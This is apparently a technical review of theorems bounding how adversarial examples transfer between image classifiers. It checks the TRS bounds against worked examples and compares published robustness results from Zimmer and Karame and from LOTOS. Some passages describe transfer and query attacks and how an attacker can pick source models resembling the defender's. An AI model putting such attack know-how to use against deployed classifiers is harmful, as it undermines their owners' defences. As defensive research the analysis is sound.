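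Suppose the target gives the correct label a confidence of 99.99%, and its scores change by at most 10 per unit of distance near the image. The loss is 0.0001, and the gradient's length is at most √2 × 0.0001 × 10, or about 0.0014. If the loss were linear, an attack of radius 1 could raise it by only about 0.0014, but a mistake requires a loss of at least 0.693. If such an attack does fool the target, nearly all of the increase must come from curvature, so β must be at least about 1.4. With these values, c_G is at least 490, but the theorem's proof requires it to be less than 1.

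This is a serious problem for the untargeted lower bound because it arises on the images that a good classifier handles best. The theorem treats the first-order change as the attack's main effect and curvature as an error, but curvature may have the larger effect for a confident classifier trained with cross-entropy.

Using the negative of a label's logit as the loss would help, since the logit's gradient need not shrink as the model becomes more confident. The lower-bound proof allows this loss, but the upper-bound proof requires a non-negative one because it applies Markov's inequality to the average loss.

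The targeted lower bound needs a corresponding condition, c_G > −ε, which the theorem omits. Without it, the formula can give impossible results. For example, with ε = 0.5, α = 0.02, error rates of 1%, c_F = −0.45, parallel gradients and c_G = −0.6, the transfer probability would be at least 165%.

Stating the condition would fix the theorem but exclude many networks. The condition requires that, for every input, a full step down the target's gradient is guaranteed to produce the attacker's label, even after allowing for curvature, so a single image on which the attack fails violates it. If the loss for that label has to fall by 4 and the gradient's length is 2, no radius is large enough unless β is below 0.5.

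The argument in *TRS* that c_G is small depends on β being small compared with the radius ε, but the paper doesn't measure β. Zhang and colleagues repeat the argument with σ in place of β. Comparing β with ε isn't meaningful, because they have different units. The argument instead needs βε²/2 to be small compared with ε times the gradient's length at each image.

### The smallest wrong-label loss

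In the targeted upper bound, ℓ_min must exclude examples of the attacker's target class, or it will be close to zero. In the untargeted version, a single confident mistake can make ℓ_min that small. If a model assigns 99.9% confidence to "dog" for an image labeled "cat", ℓ_min is at most 0.001 and the denominator is negative for any realistic radius. The image might be mislabeled in the dataset.

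The proof doesn't need images that either model misclassifies, because a transfer counts only if both models classify the clean input correctly. ℓ_min can therefore be taken over correctly classified inputs alone. On those inputs, no wrong label can have a confidence above one half, so ℓ_min is at least 0.693.

That may still be too low, since one borderline image can determine it. Another option is to set ℓ_min to a higher value, such as 3, and add to the bound the share of correctly classified images on which either model gives a wrong label a loss below that value. An ambiguous photograph then adds only one image to that share.

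### Euclidean theorems and per-pixel attacks

Zhang and colleagues write that their theorem extends to per-pixel limits, citing *TRS*, but all four gradient-based theorems in *TRS* assume a Euclidean limit. The simplest extension is to convert the per-pixel limit to a Euclidean radius, as described earlier. This is valid but loose, because the Euclidean ball includes perturbations that the attacker cannot make. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 0.02 per colour value converts to a radius of about 1.1, and a ball of that size includes perturbations that change one colour value from 0 to 1.

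A more direct extension would change the geometry of the proof. For a per-pixel limit ε, the effects of a perturbation along the two unit gradients can differ by at most

ε Σᵢ |u_G,i − u_F,i|

The cosine determines the Euclidean distance between the two unit gradients, but not the sum of the absolute differences between their values. For a given cosine, that sum over CIFAR-10's 3,072 values can vary by a factor of up to about √3,072, or 55, depending on whether the difference is concentrated in a few values or spread across all of them. Entesari and colleagues' curvature bounds cover smoothness in other norms, but a theorem for per-pixel perturbation limits also needs a different measure of gradient similarity.

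### Identifying factors instead of certifying systems

Defenders of these theorems can argue that they are meant to help researchers decide what to measure, not to certify a particular system. *TRS* describes gradient similarity and smoothness as "key factors" in transfer, and Zhang and colleagues use their lower bound as "a tool to analyze" why some source models work better than others.

The repairs partly support this reply, because the same factors remain in a local form: the cosine on most clean images, the length of the gradient there, and how much the gradient changes within the attack radius. Khromov and Singh argue similarly that sampled estimates reflect a network's behaviour more faithfully than a provable bound many orders of magnitude higher.

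A factor's presence in a bound doesn't establish its effect on actual transfer. If reducing β lowers an upper bound from 900% to 300%, the true probability could rise, fall or stay the same. The one-step inequality already identifies alignment, gradient size and curvature as relevant, under much weaker assumptions. The 2021 theorems go from a change in loss at one input to a probability over all inputs, and that step introduces most of the troublesome extremes. It is therefore reasonable to defend the theorems as useful for suggesting experiments, but the evidence that smoothness affects transfer in trained networks has to come from those experiments.

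## How tight the bounds are

A correct theorem can still give a bound too loose to use, so this section puts numbers into the formulas from *TRS*. It assumes that both models satisfy every condition in *TRS*, including the repairs that trained networks need. The calculations are this report's own, not taken from *TRS* or the papers that adapted its theorems. The numbers are invented unless a named paper measured them.

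### Two identical models

The easiest test for a lower bound on transfer is a model and its exact copy. Every perturbation that works on one also works on the other, so transfer is as high as possible. If the source has error rate η and the attack on it fails with probability at most α, the transfer probability is at least 1 − η − α, which is 97% for η = 0.01 and α = 0.02.

The targeted lower bound should come close to this figure, but, as noted earlier, it guarantees nothing for identical models. To see how far short it falls, set S_min = 1. The term with the square root then disappears, which leaves

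bound = (1 − α) − 2η − [ε(1 + α) + c_F(1 − α)] / (ε + c_G)

Both thresholds now describe the same model. For each input, let r(x) = [m(x) − ℓ(x, t)] / ‖∇ℓ(x, t)‖, which says how far along the gradient a perturbation must go to produce the attacker's label t. Then c_F is the maximum of r(x) plus a curvature allowance, and c_G is the minimum of r(x) minus the same allowance. So c_F ≥ c_G. Putting c_G in place of c_F can only raise the bound, and the numerator then becomes

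ε(1 + α) + c_G(1 − α) = (1 − α)(ε + c_G) + 2εα

Dividing by ε + c_G and subtracting gives

bound ≤ −2η − 2εα / (ε + c_G)

The lower bound on transfer probability is never positive, because the proof requires c_G to be greater than −ε. With ε = 0.5 and c_G = −0.1, the bound is −0.02 − 0.05, or −7%, although the true transfer probability for that pair of models is at least 97%.

Curvature lowers the bound. If β = 0.5 and every gradient has length 2, c_F exceeds c_G by at least βε²/2 = 0.0625, and the bound drops to −22%. The bound is exactly zero in the most favourable case, where the model is linear and makes no errors, the attack never fails, and r(x) is the same at every input.

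The untargeted lower bound fails in the same way. In that bound, c_F is a minimum and c_G is a maximum, so c_F ≤ c_G, and the same algebra shows that the bound is at most −2η − 2εα/(ε − c_G). The version by Zhang and colleagues also fails, since replacing β with a nonnegative σ doesn't change which threshold is larger. Both papers interpret the bound as C − k√(1 − S_min) with a positive C. But for identical models, S_min = 1 and the bound equals C, so C cannot be positive in that case.

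The one-step inequality passes this test. When the two models are identical, the cosine is 1 and the inequality guarantees that the loss rises by at least ε‖∇ℓ‖ − βε²/2.

### Where the lower bound loses information

For two different models, the condition for a positive bound is simplest when α and both error rates are zero:

c_G > c_F + ε√(2 − 2S_min)

A high threshold in the targeted theorem means a small move toward t is enough. Since c_F is a maximum and c_G a minimum, the theorem guarantees transfer only if the hardest input to attack on the target model G is easier than the easiest input on the source model F. This can hold in at most one direction, so if the theorem guarantees any transfer from F to G, it guarantees none from G to F.

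Dissimilar gradients add a margin to this requirement, and the margin is 1.41ε when the gradients are perpendicular. If an attack ever succeeds on the source, c_F ≥ −ε, because no perturbation can move the input further than ε down the gradient. With perpendicular gradients, c_G must therefore be above 0.41ε. The target would then have to output t even after a perturbation that moved the input 0.41ε up the gradient of the loss for t, which to first order makes t less likely.

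The proof loses information at three points, one of which is its treatment of curvature. It assumes that the source's loss curves in the attacker's favour and the target's loss curves against the attacker, even when the two models are identical and their losses curve in the same way.

The bounds are also loose because the proof uses worst-case constants. The attack succeeds on the source at a given input only if δ · u_F is at most that input's own threshold. The proof replaces all of these thresholds with the highest one, c_F, and the target's thresholds with the lowest, c_G. For identical linear models, comparing thresholds input by input would show that every successful attack transfers. After the replacement, the proof can't show whether attacks transfer for inputs whose thresholds fall between c_G and c_F.

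Markov's inequality does the most avoidable damage. Consider identical linear models in which every input has the same threshold, −0.1, so that c_F = c_G = −0.1. The proof has already established that δ · u_F exceeds −0.1 with probability at most α = 2%. Since u_G = u_F, the attack on the target also fails with probability at most 2%. But the proof first turns this 2% into a bound on an average and then uses Markov's inequality to turn the average back into a probability. With ε = 0.5, the result is

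[0.5 × 1.02 − 0.1 × 0.98] / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.412 / 0.4 = 103%

The proof does not need this detour. Its lemma about the two gradients shows that δ · u_G exceeds c_F + ε√(2 − 2S_min) with probability at most α. If c_G is at least that large, the attack fails on the target with probability at most α, and so

Pr(transfer) ≥ 1 − η_F − η_G − 2α

Whenever the published bound is positive, c_G meets this condition, so the direct argument applies and gives a guarantee at least as strong. The table compares the two bounds using the earlier example, with ε = 0.5, α = 0.02, error rates of 1%, c_F = −0.45 and c_G = 0.

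| Lowest similarity | Published lower bound | Without Markov's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 94% |
| 0.6 | vacuous | 94% |
| 0.5 | vacuous | no guarantee |

The improved guarantee stays at 94% until gradient similarity falls to about 0.595, then disappears. *TRS* concludes from its formula that the guaranteed transfer rate rises steadily with similarity. The steady rise comes from Markov's inequality, while the assumptions support only a similarity threshold, whose position depends on the two models.

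### An untargeted bound that presupposes transfer

The untargeted lower bound has a further problem when the loss is cross-entropy. Its proof requires c_G < ε, which means that at every clean input

m_G(x) − ℓ_G(x, y) + βε²/2 < ε‖∇ℓ_G(x, y)‖

where m_G(x) is the target's smallest loss for any wrong label on the adversarial example. A loss can't be negative, so a step of length ε straight down the gradient can't take it below zero. If the smoothness condition covers that step, the Taylor inequality gives

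ε‖∇ℓ_G(x, y)‖ ≤ ℓ_G(x, y) + βε²/2

Combining the two inequalities cancels the curvature terms and leaves

m_G(x) < 2ℓ_G(x, y)

With cross-entropy, doubling a loss squares the corresponding confidence. So if the target gives the correct label a confidence of p on the clean image, it must give some wrong label a confidence above p² on the adversarial example. For p = 0.9, p² is 0.81. Whenever p is above about 0.71, p² is above 0.5, so the target predicts the wrong label.

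The theorem applies only if the attack already fools the target on every clean image that the target classifies correctly with more than 71% confidence. This requirement holds for any β, so making the target smoother doesn't remove it.

### How little similarity changes the upper bound

In the upper bound, gradient similarity affects only the multiplier of εB, which is 2 for parallel gradients, 1.71 for perpendicular ones and 1 for opposite ones. For an example, let each model have an expected loss of 0.1, and let ℓ_min = 2, B = 1 and ε = 0.5. With perpendicular gradients and β = 0.5, the denominator is

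2 − 0.5 × 1.707 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 1.021

and the bound is 0.2/1.021, or 20%. The other entries follow in the same way.

| Highest similarity | Upper bound, β = 0.5 | Upper bound, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (parallel) | 23% | 40% |
| 0 (perpendicular) | 20% | 31% |
| −1 (opposite) | 15% | 20% |

Going from parallel to perpendicular gradients reduces the bound by about three percentage points when β = 0.5 and by nine when β = 2. Lowering β from 2 to 0.5 with perpendicular gradients reduces it by 11 points.

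Gradient similarity has a small effect on the bound because the proof uses it only to limit how far one perturbation can raise the loss for y on both models. The proof allows the loss for t to fall by the full εB, plus a curvature term, whatever the angle between the gradients, so even exactly opposite gradients give a bound of 15%.

The earlier, cruder bound, which ignores the target model, is tighter than every entry in the table. An attack can fool the source only where the clean loss for y was at least ℓ_min − 2εB = 2 − 1 = 1, and by Markov's inequality the probability of that is at most 0.1/1, or 10%. This single-model bound holds for any target, any angle and any β. The two-model bound is 13% even with β = 0 and opposite gradients.

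The single-model bound requires the input space to be convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. This ensures that the gradient norm is at most B everywhere on the segment from x to x + δ. The set of images with pixel values from 0 to 1 is convex.

For perpendicular gradients and β = 0.5, the two-model bound is lower only if

0.2 / (ℓ_min − 0.979) < 0.1 / (ℓ_min − 1)

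or if ℓ_min is between 0.979 and 1, where the single-model bound doesn't apply. Solving the inequality gives ℓ_min < 1.021, so the two-model bound does better only when ℓ_min is between 0.979 and 1.021. Throughout that range it exceeds 400%, so it is vacuous. For it to drop below 100% anywhere in the range, each model's expected loss would have to be below about 0.021.

With β = 0, perpendicular gradients help over a small range, when ℓ_min is between about 1.05 and 1.15. In that range, the two-model bound is below both the single-model bound and 100%, but never below 68%. If β is above 0.59, the two-model bound with perpendicular gradients is not better than the single-model bound at any ℓ_min.

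Combining the two arguments shows how much the angle contributes. If the attack transfers, both models must have had a clean loss of at least 1, by the single-model argument. At least one must have had a loss of at least 1.021, by the argument in *TRS*, so the two losses add up to at least 2.021. Their sum is 0.2 on average, so by Markov's inequality the probability of transfer is at most 0.2/2.021, or 9.9%. The bound for two identical models is 10.0%, so perpendicular gradients improve the guarantee by 0.1 percentage points in this example.

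Markov's inequality is loose here too. A transfer counts only if the source classifies the clean image correctly. Under the single-model argument, the source's loss on that image must also be at least 1, which means a confidence of at most 37% in the correct label. Anyone with a test set can count the images that meet both conditions. If 0.5% do, the transfer probability is at most 0.5%, apart from sampling error, instead of 10%.

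### When a low upper bound says little about transfer

The upper bound is low in this example because attacks rarely work on either model. In at most 10% of cases, the source classifies the clean image correctly and then outputs t under attack. With a clean error rate of 1%, α, the permitted failure rate on the source, must therefore be at least 89%.

The lower bound, by contrast, can be positive only if the attack fails on the source less than half the time, unless c_G exceeds ε. Its Markov term includes 2εα/(ε + c_G), which is at least α when c_G ≤ ε, so the whole bound is at most 1 − 2α. At α = 0.89, that is −78%. *TRS* points out that reducing β brings the two bounds closer together, but in this example the lower bound is still far below zero even at β = 0.

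Part of the difficulty is that transfer is defined as a joint probability, which is low whenever the attack on the source model is weak. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that this definition doesn't allow accurate comparisons between settings. It recommends a conditional rate, which counts only inputs that both models classify correctly and on which the attack fools the source.

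The identical models show why this matters for the upper bound. Their conditional transfer rate is 100%, but the formula bounds the joint probability at 23%. Both figures are correct, so a defender with an ensemble of identical models could cite the 23% even though the extra copies do nothing to lower it.

### What published measurements imply

Nobody appears to have published a value of either bound for a trained network. The main experiments in *TRS* measure attack success and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues use their lower bound to decide which properties of the source model to study, then plot average curvature and average cosine similarity. Zimmer and Karame average the curvature over 100 CIFAR-10 images and compare gradients on all 10,000 test images. The formulas for the bounds use extreme values, which these averages cannot replace.

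A valid upper bound can't be lower than the true transfer rate, so published transfer rates limit how useful the upper bound could be. Zhang and colleagues attacked a normally trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested the resulting adversarial examples on four other networks.

| Limit per pixel value | Lowest untargeted success rate | Highest untargeted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 42% (VGG-16) | 71% (DenseNet-121) |
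| 8/255 | 71% (VGG-16) | 93% (DenseNet-121) |
| 16/255 | 91% (VGG-16) | 99% (DenseNet-121) |

For ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 at 8/255, a correctly calculated upper bound must be about 93% or higher, with a small allowance for mistakes on clean images. The formula can only give a high or vacuous bound for ordinary networks at these radii. It could be informative for much smaller perturbations or for models trained to resist attack.

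Measured gradient cosines are also far below what the lower bound needs. Zimmer and Karame found a median of about 0.25 between a fixed source and targets trained at the higher learning rates they tried. The median approached zero as they lowered the target's learning rate. Even if every image had a cosine of 0.25, the targeted bound could be positive only if c_G exceeded c_F by at least 1.22ε. For the untargeted bound to be positive, c_G would have to be negative, so on every image the attack would have to make the target more confident in a wrong label than it had been in the right one.

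In the invented example, reducing the cosine from 0.25 to 0 would lower the upper bound from 20.4% to 19.6%. In Zimmer and Karame's experiment, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised a single target's accuracy under transfer attack from 0% to 48%, while its clean accuracy fell from 95% to 83%. The attack used ten source models at once, and the learning rate changed curvature as well as the cosine, so we can't attribute the full 48-point gain to the cosine. Still, the 0.8-point change in the bound is tiny by comparison.

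*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* isolates the effect of the angle better in an experiment with small networks. Training pairs of networks to have perpendicular rather than parallel gradients cut transfer by a factor of more than five. In the invented example with β = 0.5, the same change lowers the upper bound only from 23% to 20%. The angle can evidently affect transfer much more than the formula suggests.

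### Nearly perpendicular gradients and successful transfer

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* provides the best-known case in which the angle between gradients predicted little about transfer. It compared five ImageNet classifiers (three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, so errors on clean images do not affect the results. For each pair of networks, the average cosine between their gradients was 0.01 to 0.04.

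Perturbation size here is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. The experiments used two versions of an iterative attack, both of which fooled the source model on every photograph. They also included a single step along the source model's gradient, and random noise.

| Perturbation | Typical change per value | Share of photographs that fooled another network |
|---|---|---|
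| Iterative attack, small | 1.2 to 1.6 | 0% to 16% |
| Iterative attack, large | about 23 | 61% to 95% |
| One gradient step | about 23.5 | 75% to 93% |
| Random noise | about 23.6 | 14% to 33% |

The large perturbations are visible, and noise of that size causes some errors by itself. But the gradient step, though almost perpendicular to the target's gradient, caused far more errors than noise did.

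A small cosine might explain part of this. In the linear approximation, a step of 23.5 with a cosine of 0.02 has the same effect on the target as a step of about 0.5 along the target's own gradient. Steps of 1.2 to 1.6 fooled every network in a white-box attack. The experiments did not measure the smallest step that would work, so 0.5 may be enough for many photographs.

Curvature probably matters as well. Going from the small attack to the large one multiplies the first-order effect by about 18 and the curvature margin by about 300. The paper mapped the region around one photograph of an anemone fish in which each network still gave the right answer. Moving along VGG-16's gradient soon took the image out of that region. Moving the opposite way, which at first makes the right answer more likely on VGG-16, also took it out much sooner than moving in a random direction. This couldn't happen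 with a linear loss, and the paper attributes it to the gradient changing direction over longer distances.

The cosine also fails to explain why transfer rates differ between pairs of models. GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 had an average cosine of 0.01, which is the same in both directions. Yet 89% of the large iterative attacks made on ResNet-152 fooled GoogLeNet, while only 61% of those made on GoogLeNet fooled ResNet-152. The upper bound in *TRS* is also the same in both directions, so it would have to be at least 89% for this pair. The highest transfer rate, 95%, was from VGG-16 to GoogLeNet, a pair with a cosine of 0.02. The two deepest ResNets had the highest cosine, 0.04, but transfer rates of 81% and 87%.

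The untargeted lower bound probably applies to none of these pairs. At least five of the 100 photographs survived every iterative attack on another network, and a single surviving photograph with a clean confidence above 71% violates the theorem's condition.

Targeted attacks on the same networks, by contrast, rarely transferred. With perturbations of about 23, only 0% to 4% of examples made on one network caused another to output the attacker's chosen label. When a single step along VGG-16's gradient fooled two networks, they gave the same wrong label in only 13% to 35% of cases, depending on the pair. *TRS* uses the same S_min and S_max for targeted and untargeted attacks, because it takes both extremes over all labels, so its bounds for the two kinds of attack can differ only through the other constants.

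Work on decision boundaries offers another explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks with dissimilar gradients. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found that different models' boundaries lie close together in arbitrary directions, adversarial or not. They also estimated that adversarial examples span a continuous region with about 25 dimensions, and argued that higher-dimensional regions are more likely to overlap between models. The cosine between two models' gradients compares only one direction from each, so it can be close to zero while many other directions lead to errors on both.

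## Whether a defender should make the target model smoother

Researchers have drawn opposite advice from the upper bound in *TRS*. *TRS* recommends smooth models with dissimilar gradients, while Zimmer and Karame advise defenders who fear transfer attacks to make the target less smooth. Their experiments show large gains from doing so, but the bound does not explain these gains, which may also depend on the attacker using source models unlike the target.

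### One bound, two recommendations

Zimmer and Karame give each model its own constants, which splits the bound into a source term and a target term:

Pr(transfer) ≤ ξ_F/D_F + ξ_G/D_G

For the target,

D_G = ℓ_min,G − εB_G(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − σ_G ε²

where ℓ_min,G is the smallest loss that the target gives to any wrong label on a clean input. D_F has the same form, with the source's values. The paper's appendix shows only that the split bound is lower than the original one, which doesn't prove it valid. But the proof in *TRS* works just as well with separate constants, provided that β stays in place of σ. Replacing β with σ requires the extra assumption, discussed earlier, about curvature along the attacker's path.

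With everything else fixed, the formula gives a larger bound when the target is less smooth, because a higher σ_G makes the divisor, D_G, smaller. Zimmer and Karame's proposition is the opposite, that the bound falls as σ_G rises. The table uses the invented values from the discussion of tightness (expected losses of 0.1, ℓ_min = 2, B = 1 and ε = 0.5), with the source's σ at 0.5.

| Target's σ | Bound at a highest similarity of 0.25 | Bound at a highest similarity of 0 |
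|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.4% | 19.6% |
| 1 | 21.9% | 20.9% |
| 2 | 26.7% | 25.3% |

The problem is easy to miss because "smoothness" is ambiguous. Zimmer and Karame write that training settings can "reduce smoothness and gradient similarity" and thereby reduce the bound. Reducing σ would reduce the bound, but a less smooth model has a larger σ.

Their conclusion can follow from the formula only if gradient similarity falls fast enough to outweigh the added curvature. In the example, a fall in similarity from 0.25 to 0 offsets a rise in σ_G from 0.5 to about 0.82, and any further rise in σ_G leaves the bound higher than before. The target's other constants may also raise the bound. A less smooth model may well have longer gradients, which increases B_G, and if it is also less accurate, ξ_G probably increases too.

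Zimmer and Karame also cite Demontis and colleagues for the idea that examples made on smooth sources transfer poorly to targets with more variable loss landscapes. But that variability comes from retraining the source, not from the target's curvature. Demontis and colleagues also advised defenders to prefer simpler models.

The one-step inequality explains the experiments better. When the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients is near zero, the outcome depends mostly on curvature, which can raise or lower the target's loss. A less smooth target may therefore resist the attack, but this isn't guaranteed.

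### From learning rate to curvature and similarity

Zimmer and Karame varied smoothness by changing four ordinary training settings, mainly the learning rate, which scales each update to the model's weights. A small learning rate lets training settle where the training loss bends sharply as the weights change. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss with curvature h, a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. If ηh exceeds 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, and training can't settle there. At a learning rate of 0.1, training can settle only where h is below 20, but at 0.0001 the limit is 20,000. In practice, training uses small batches of images and momentum, so these limits are only approximate.

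That argument concerns curvature with respect to the weights, whereas the transfer bounds depend on curvature with respect to the input. Zimmer and Karame rely on earlier work linking the two and check the link on CIFAR-10 by measuring the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian on 100 images. Lower learning rates gave larger eigenvalues and also produced the fall in median cosine described earlier, from about 0.25 towards zero.

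So curvature rose as similarity fell. Their argument depends on this pattern, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. The bound uses the highest cosine, and a falling median doesn't show how far the highest value fell.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For the transfer attack, Zimmer and Karame used ten source models of various architectures, all trained with default settings. The attack searches for a perturbation in a flat region where the sources' losses are high. The query-based attack, SquareAttack, sends altered images to the target and uses the scores it returns, with a limit of 500 queries per image. Both attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, and each ran on 1,000 test images.

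The targets included single models and ensembles that average their members' scores. In some ensembles every member trained on the whole dataset, while in others, which the paper calls distributed, each member trained on a separate part of it. The table shows the effect of lowering the learning rate from 0.1, the default for CIFAR-10, to 0.001. All rows but the last are for CIFAR-10.

| Target | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer attack | Robust accuracy, query attack |
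|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 95% → 89% | 0% → 31% | 26% → 20% |
| Seven models, all data each | 96% → 92% | 0% → 28% | 40% → 35% |
| Three models, separate shares | 92% → 83% | 7% → 66% | 48% → 32% |
| Three models, separate shares with uneven classes | 90% → 81% | 21% → 63% | 42% → 31% |
| Seven models, separate shares | 86% → 74% | 63% → 67% | 41% → 29% |
| One model, ImageNet | 69% → 47% | 11% → 20% | 34% → 12% |

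In every row, the lower learning rate improved robustness to transfer attacks and reduced robustness to query attacks. The paper's headline gains, "up to 64%" against transfer attacks and 28% against query attacks, are in percentage points. Against transfer attacks, the three-model ensemble with separate shares rose from 2% robust accuracy at learning rates of 0.2 and 0.4 to 66% at 0.001, a gain of 59 points over the default rate. Against query attacks, the same kind of ensemble rose from 20% at a learning rate of 0.0001 to 48% at 0.1, but its clean accuracy also rose from 75% to 92%, which accounts for some of the improvement.

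Small differences in the query results mean little. All four of the paper's sweeps, one for each training setting, include the default configuration, and a single default model's robust accuracy under query attack ranged from 26% to 34% across them. The 22-point fall on ImageNet is much larger than that eight-point spread. The defender there also lost 22 points of clean accuracy and gained nine points against transfer attacks, a tradeoff few defenders would accept.

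Dividing the training data among the models had as large an effect as lowering the learning rate. At the default learning rate, seven models each trained on all the data had 0% robust accuracy under transfer attack, while seven each trained on a separate share had 63%. Zimmer and Karame attribute this to sharper minima and less similar gradients, but they measured curvature and gradient similarity only for targets with different learning rates. Another possible reason is that these targets had far less training data than the sources, which used default settings, so the targets and sources learned different things.

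The results for weight decay, a penalty on large weights, make this explanation more plausible. Stronger weight decay should make a model smoother. Reducing it from the default of 0.0005 to 0.000004 raised a single model's robust accuracy under transfer attack from 0% to 41%. Increasing it to 0.01 also raised robust accuracy, to 11%, although clean accuracy fell to 79%. Moving away from the attacker's settings in either direction gave some protection, but weakening the weight decay gave much more.

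The weight-decay sweep also shows that the trade-off with query attacks can vary. At a weight decay of 0.000004, robust accuracy under query attack was 26%, compared with 28% at the default, which is well within the variation between sweeps. Zimmer and Karame exploited this by searching 100 combinations of the four settings for each type of target. Their recommended ensemble of seven models with full data had 90% clean accuracy, 47% robust accuracy under transfer attack and 46% under query attack. It was trained with a learning rate of about 0.14, higher than the default, so a defender doesn't need a low learning rate to gain some protection against transfer.

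### Why a smooth target can resist both attacks

Zimmer and Karame's case for smooth targets under query attack rests on an inequality from earlier work on curvature. Let c be the increase in loss that an attacker needs and g the target's input gradient. Any perturbation that achieves the increase then satisfies

‖δ‖ ≥ c/‖g‖ − 2σ_G c²/‖g‖³

provided that σ_G also limits the curvature along the way. If c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 2, the attacker needs a perturbation of length at least 0.375 when σ_G is 0.5. When σ_G is 1.5, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.125.

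The inequality holds regardless of how the attacker found the perturbation, so it covers transferred examples as well as those found by querying the target. If no perturbation within the attack radius can fool the target, then none made on another model can. Smoothing can help an attacker exploit aligned gradients, but only while some perturbation within that radius can still fool the target.

Zimmer and Karame's own comparison with adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, supports this point. Zhang and colleagues found that this training reduces curvature at clean images.

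| Single model on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer attack | Robust accuracy, query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 95% | 0% | 26% to 34% |
| Best tuned settings | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

The adversarially trained model did better than the tuned one against both attacks, at almost the same clean accuracy. Zimmer and Karame did not measure its curvature, and adversarial training does more than smooth a model. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a rule that less smooth targets resist transfer better. A defender may do better at either extreme of smoothness than with default settings. The advantage of tuning is that it takes less compute. Adversarial training can take up to 40 GPU hours per model, while the recommended settings shortened training from an average of 186 passes through the data to 41.

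### Ensembles with smaller Lipschitz constants

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, found a different drawback of smoothness. They limited how fast a model's output can change with its input. This is smoothness in the Lipschitz sense, and it does not directly limit β. As they tightened the limit on the members of an ensemble, each member became harder to attack, but successful attacks on one member fooled the others more often.

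To impose the limit, they clipped each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. Even with every layer clipped to 1, a ResNet-18 can have a Lipschitz constant above 1, because its skip connections add each block's input back to its output. Each of the network's eight blocks can therefore stretch a change by a factor of 2. Tighter clipping still lowers the upper limit on the whole network's Lipschitz constant.

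Their theoretical argument compares the two models' average losses on examples made against F. If each model's loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

|R_F(x′) − R_G(x′)| ≤ 2Lε + |R_F(x) − R_G(x)|

where R is a model's average loss, on the adversarial examples x′ or the clean inputs x. The proof is short. A perturbation of length ε can move each loss by at most Lε, so it can widen the gap between them by at most 2Lε.

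The inequality is correct but implies little about transfer. Suppose both models have an average clean loss of 0.1, with L = 0.1 and ε = 0.5. Their average losses on adversarial examples can then differ by no more than 0.1, but neither can exceed 0.15. The models behave alike because the attack barely affects either. The inequality doesn't show what happens on the few images where the attack fools the source, which are the only images that count towards the transfer rate in this paper. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues present the link as a conjecture, and a later thesis, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, still does.

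They also suggest that clipping leaves each model with fewer ways to fit the data, so two models are more likely to learn similar functions. This mechanism is more convincing and would explain why transfer rises, but it concerns similarity between models and doesn't follow from the inequality.

A higher transfer rate among an ensemble's members doesn't necessarily make the ensemble less robust. In a hypothetical example, if clipping lowered an attack's success rate on the source model from 90% to 50% but raised the share of those successes that transfer from 40% to 60%, the share of images that fool both models would fall from 36% to 30%. The following table gives the measured robust accuracy of ResNet-18 ensembles on CIFAR-10 against a 50-step attack that used separately trained source models.

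| Training | One model | Three models | Nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclipped | 16.1% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Clipped to 1 | 26.2% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
| Clipped and orthogonalised | – | 32.2% | 45.1% |

Clipping raised robust accuracy by about ten points at every ensemble size, so the defender gained from smoother members overall. But going from one clipped model to nine added only 1.3 points, which suggests that nearly every adversarial example that fooled one member also fooled the rest.

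The last row shows the effect of the paper's own method, also called LOTOS. For each layer, it finds the input direction that the layer stretches most and penalises the matching layer in every other model for responding strongly to it. With the clipping unchanged, this lowered the transfer rate between members by about 20% and made adding members worthwhile. Using random directions instead had little effect. Smoothness and similarity can therefore change independently, at least to some extent.

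Clipping also helped ensembles that already had a penalty on gradient similarity. Three ResNet-18 models trained with the method from *TRS* had a robust accuracy of 30.8% on CIFAR-10, which rose to 35.9% with clipping and to 41.5% when orthogonalisation was added. Clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 92.7%. These results fit the original advice to combine smoothness with dissimilar gradients.

### The attacker's choice of source

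The benefit of clipping depended heavily on the source model. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues attacked their three-model ensembles, this time without batch normalisation layers, using source models that were either unclipped or clipped at one of four levels.

| Source | Robust accuracy of unclipped target | Robust accuracy of clipped target |
|---|---|---|
| Unclipped | 19.3% | 39.0% |
| Clipped, four levels | 13.1% to 15.7% | 12.9% to 19.8% |

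Most of the protection from clipping the target disappeared when the attacker's models resembled the defender's. Clipping improved the target's results by almost 20 points against unclipped sources, but by less than seven at best against clipped ones. At one of the four levels, the clipped ensemble did worse against clipped sources than the unclipped ensemble did, with 12.9% compared to 15.7%.

This raises a doubt about Zimmer and Karame's results, because their source models always used default settings. An attacker who guessed that the target had a low learning rate could train source models the same way. The cosine might then recover, or it might stay near zero because less smooth models also differ more from one another. Their experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities, and a defender who publishes the training settings needs to know which is correct.

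### Shared sensitivity among adversarially trained models

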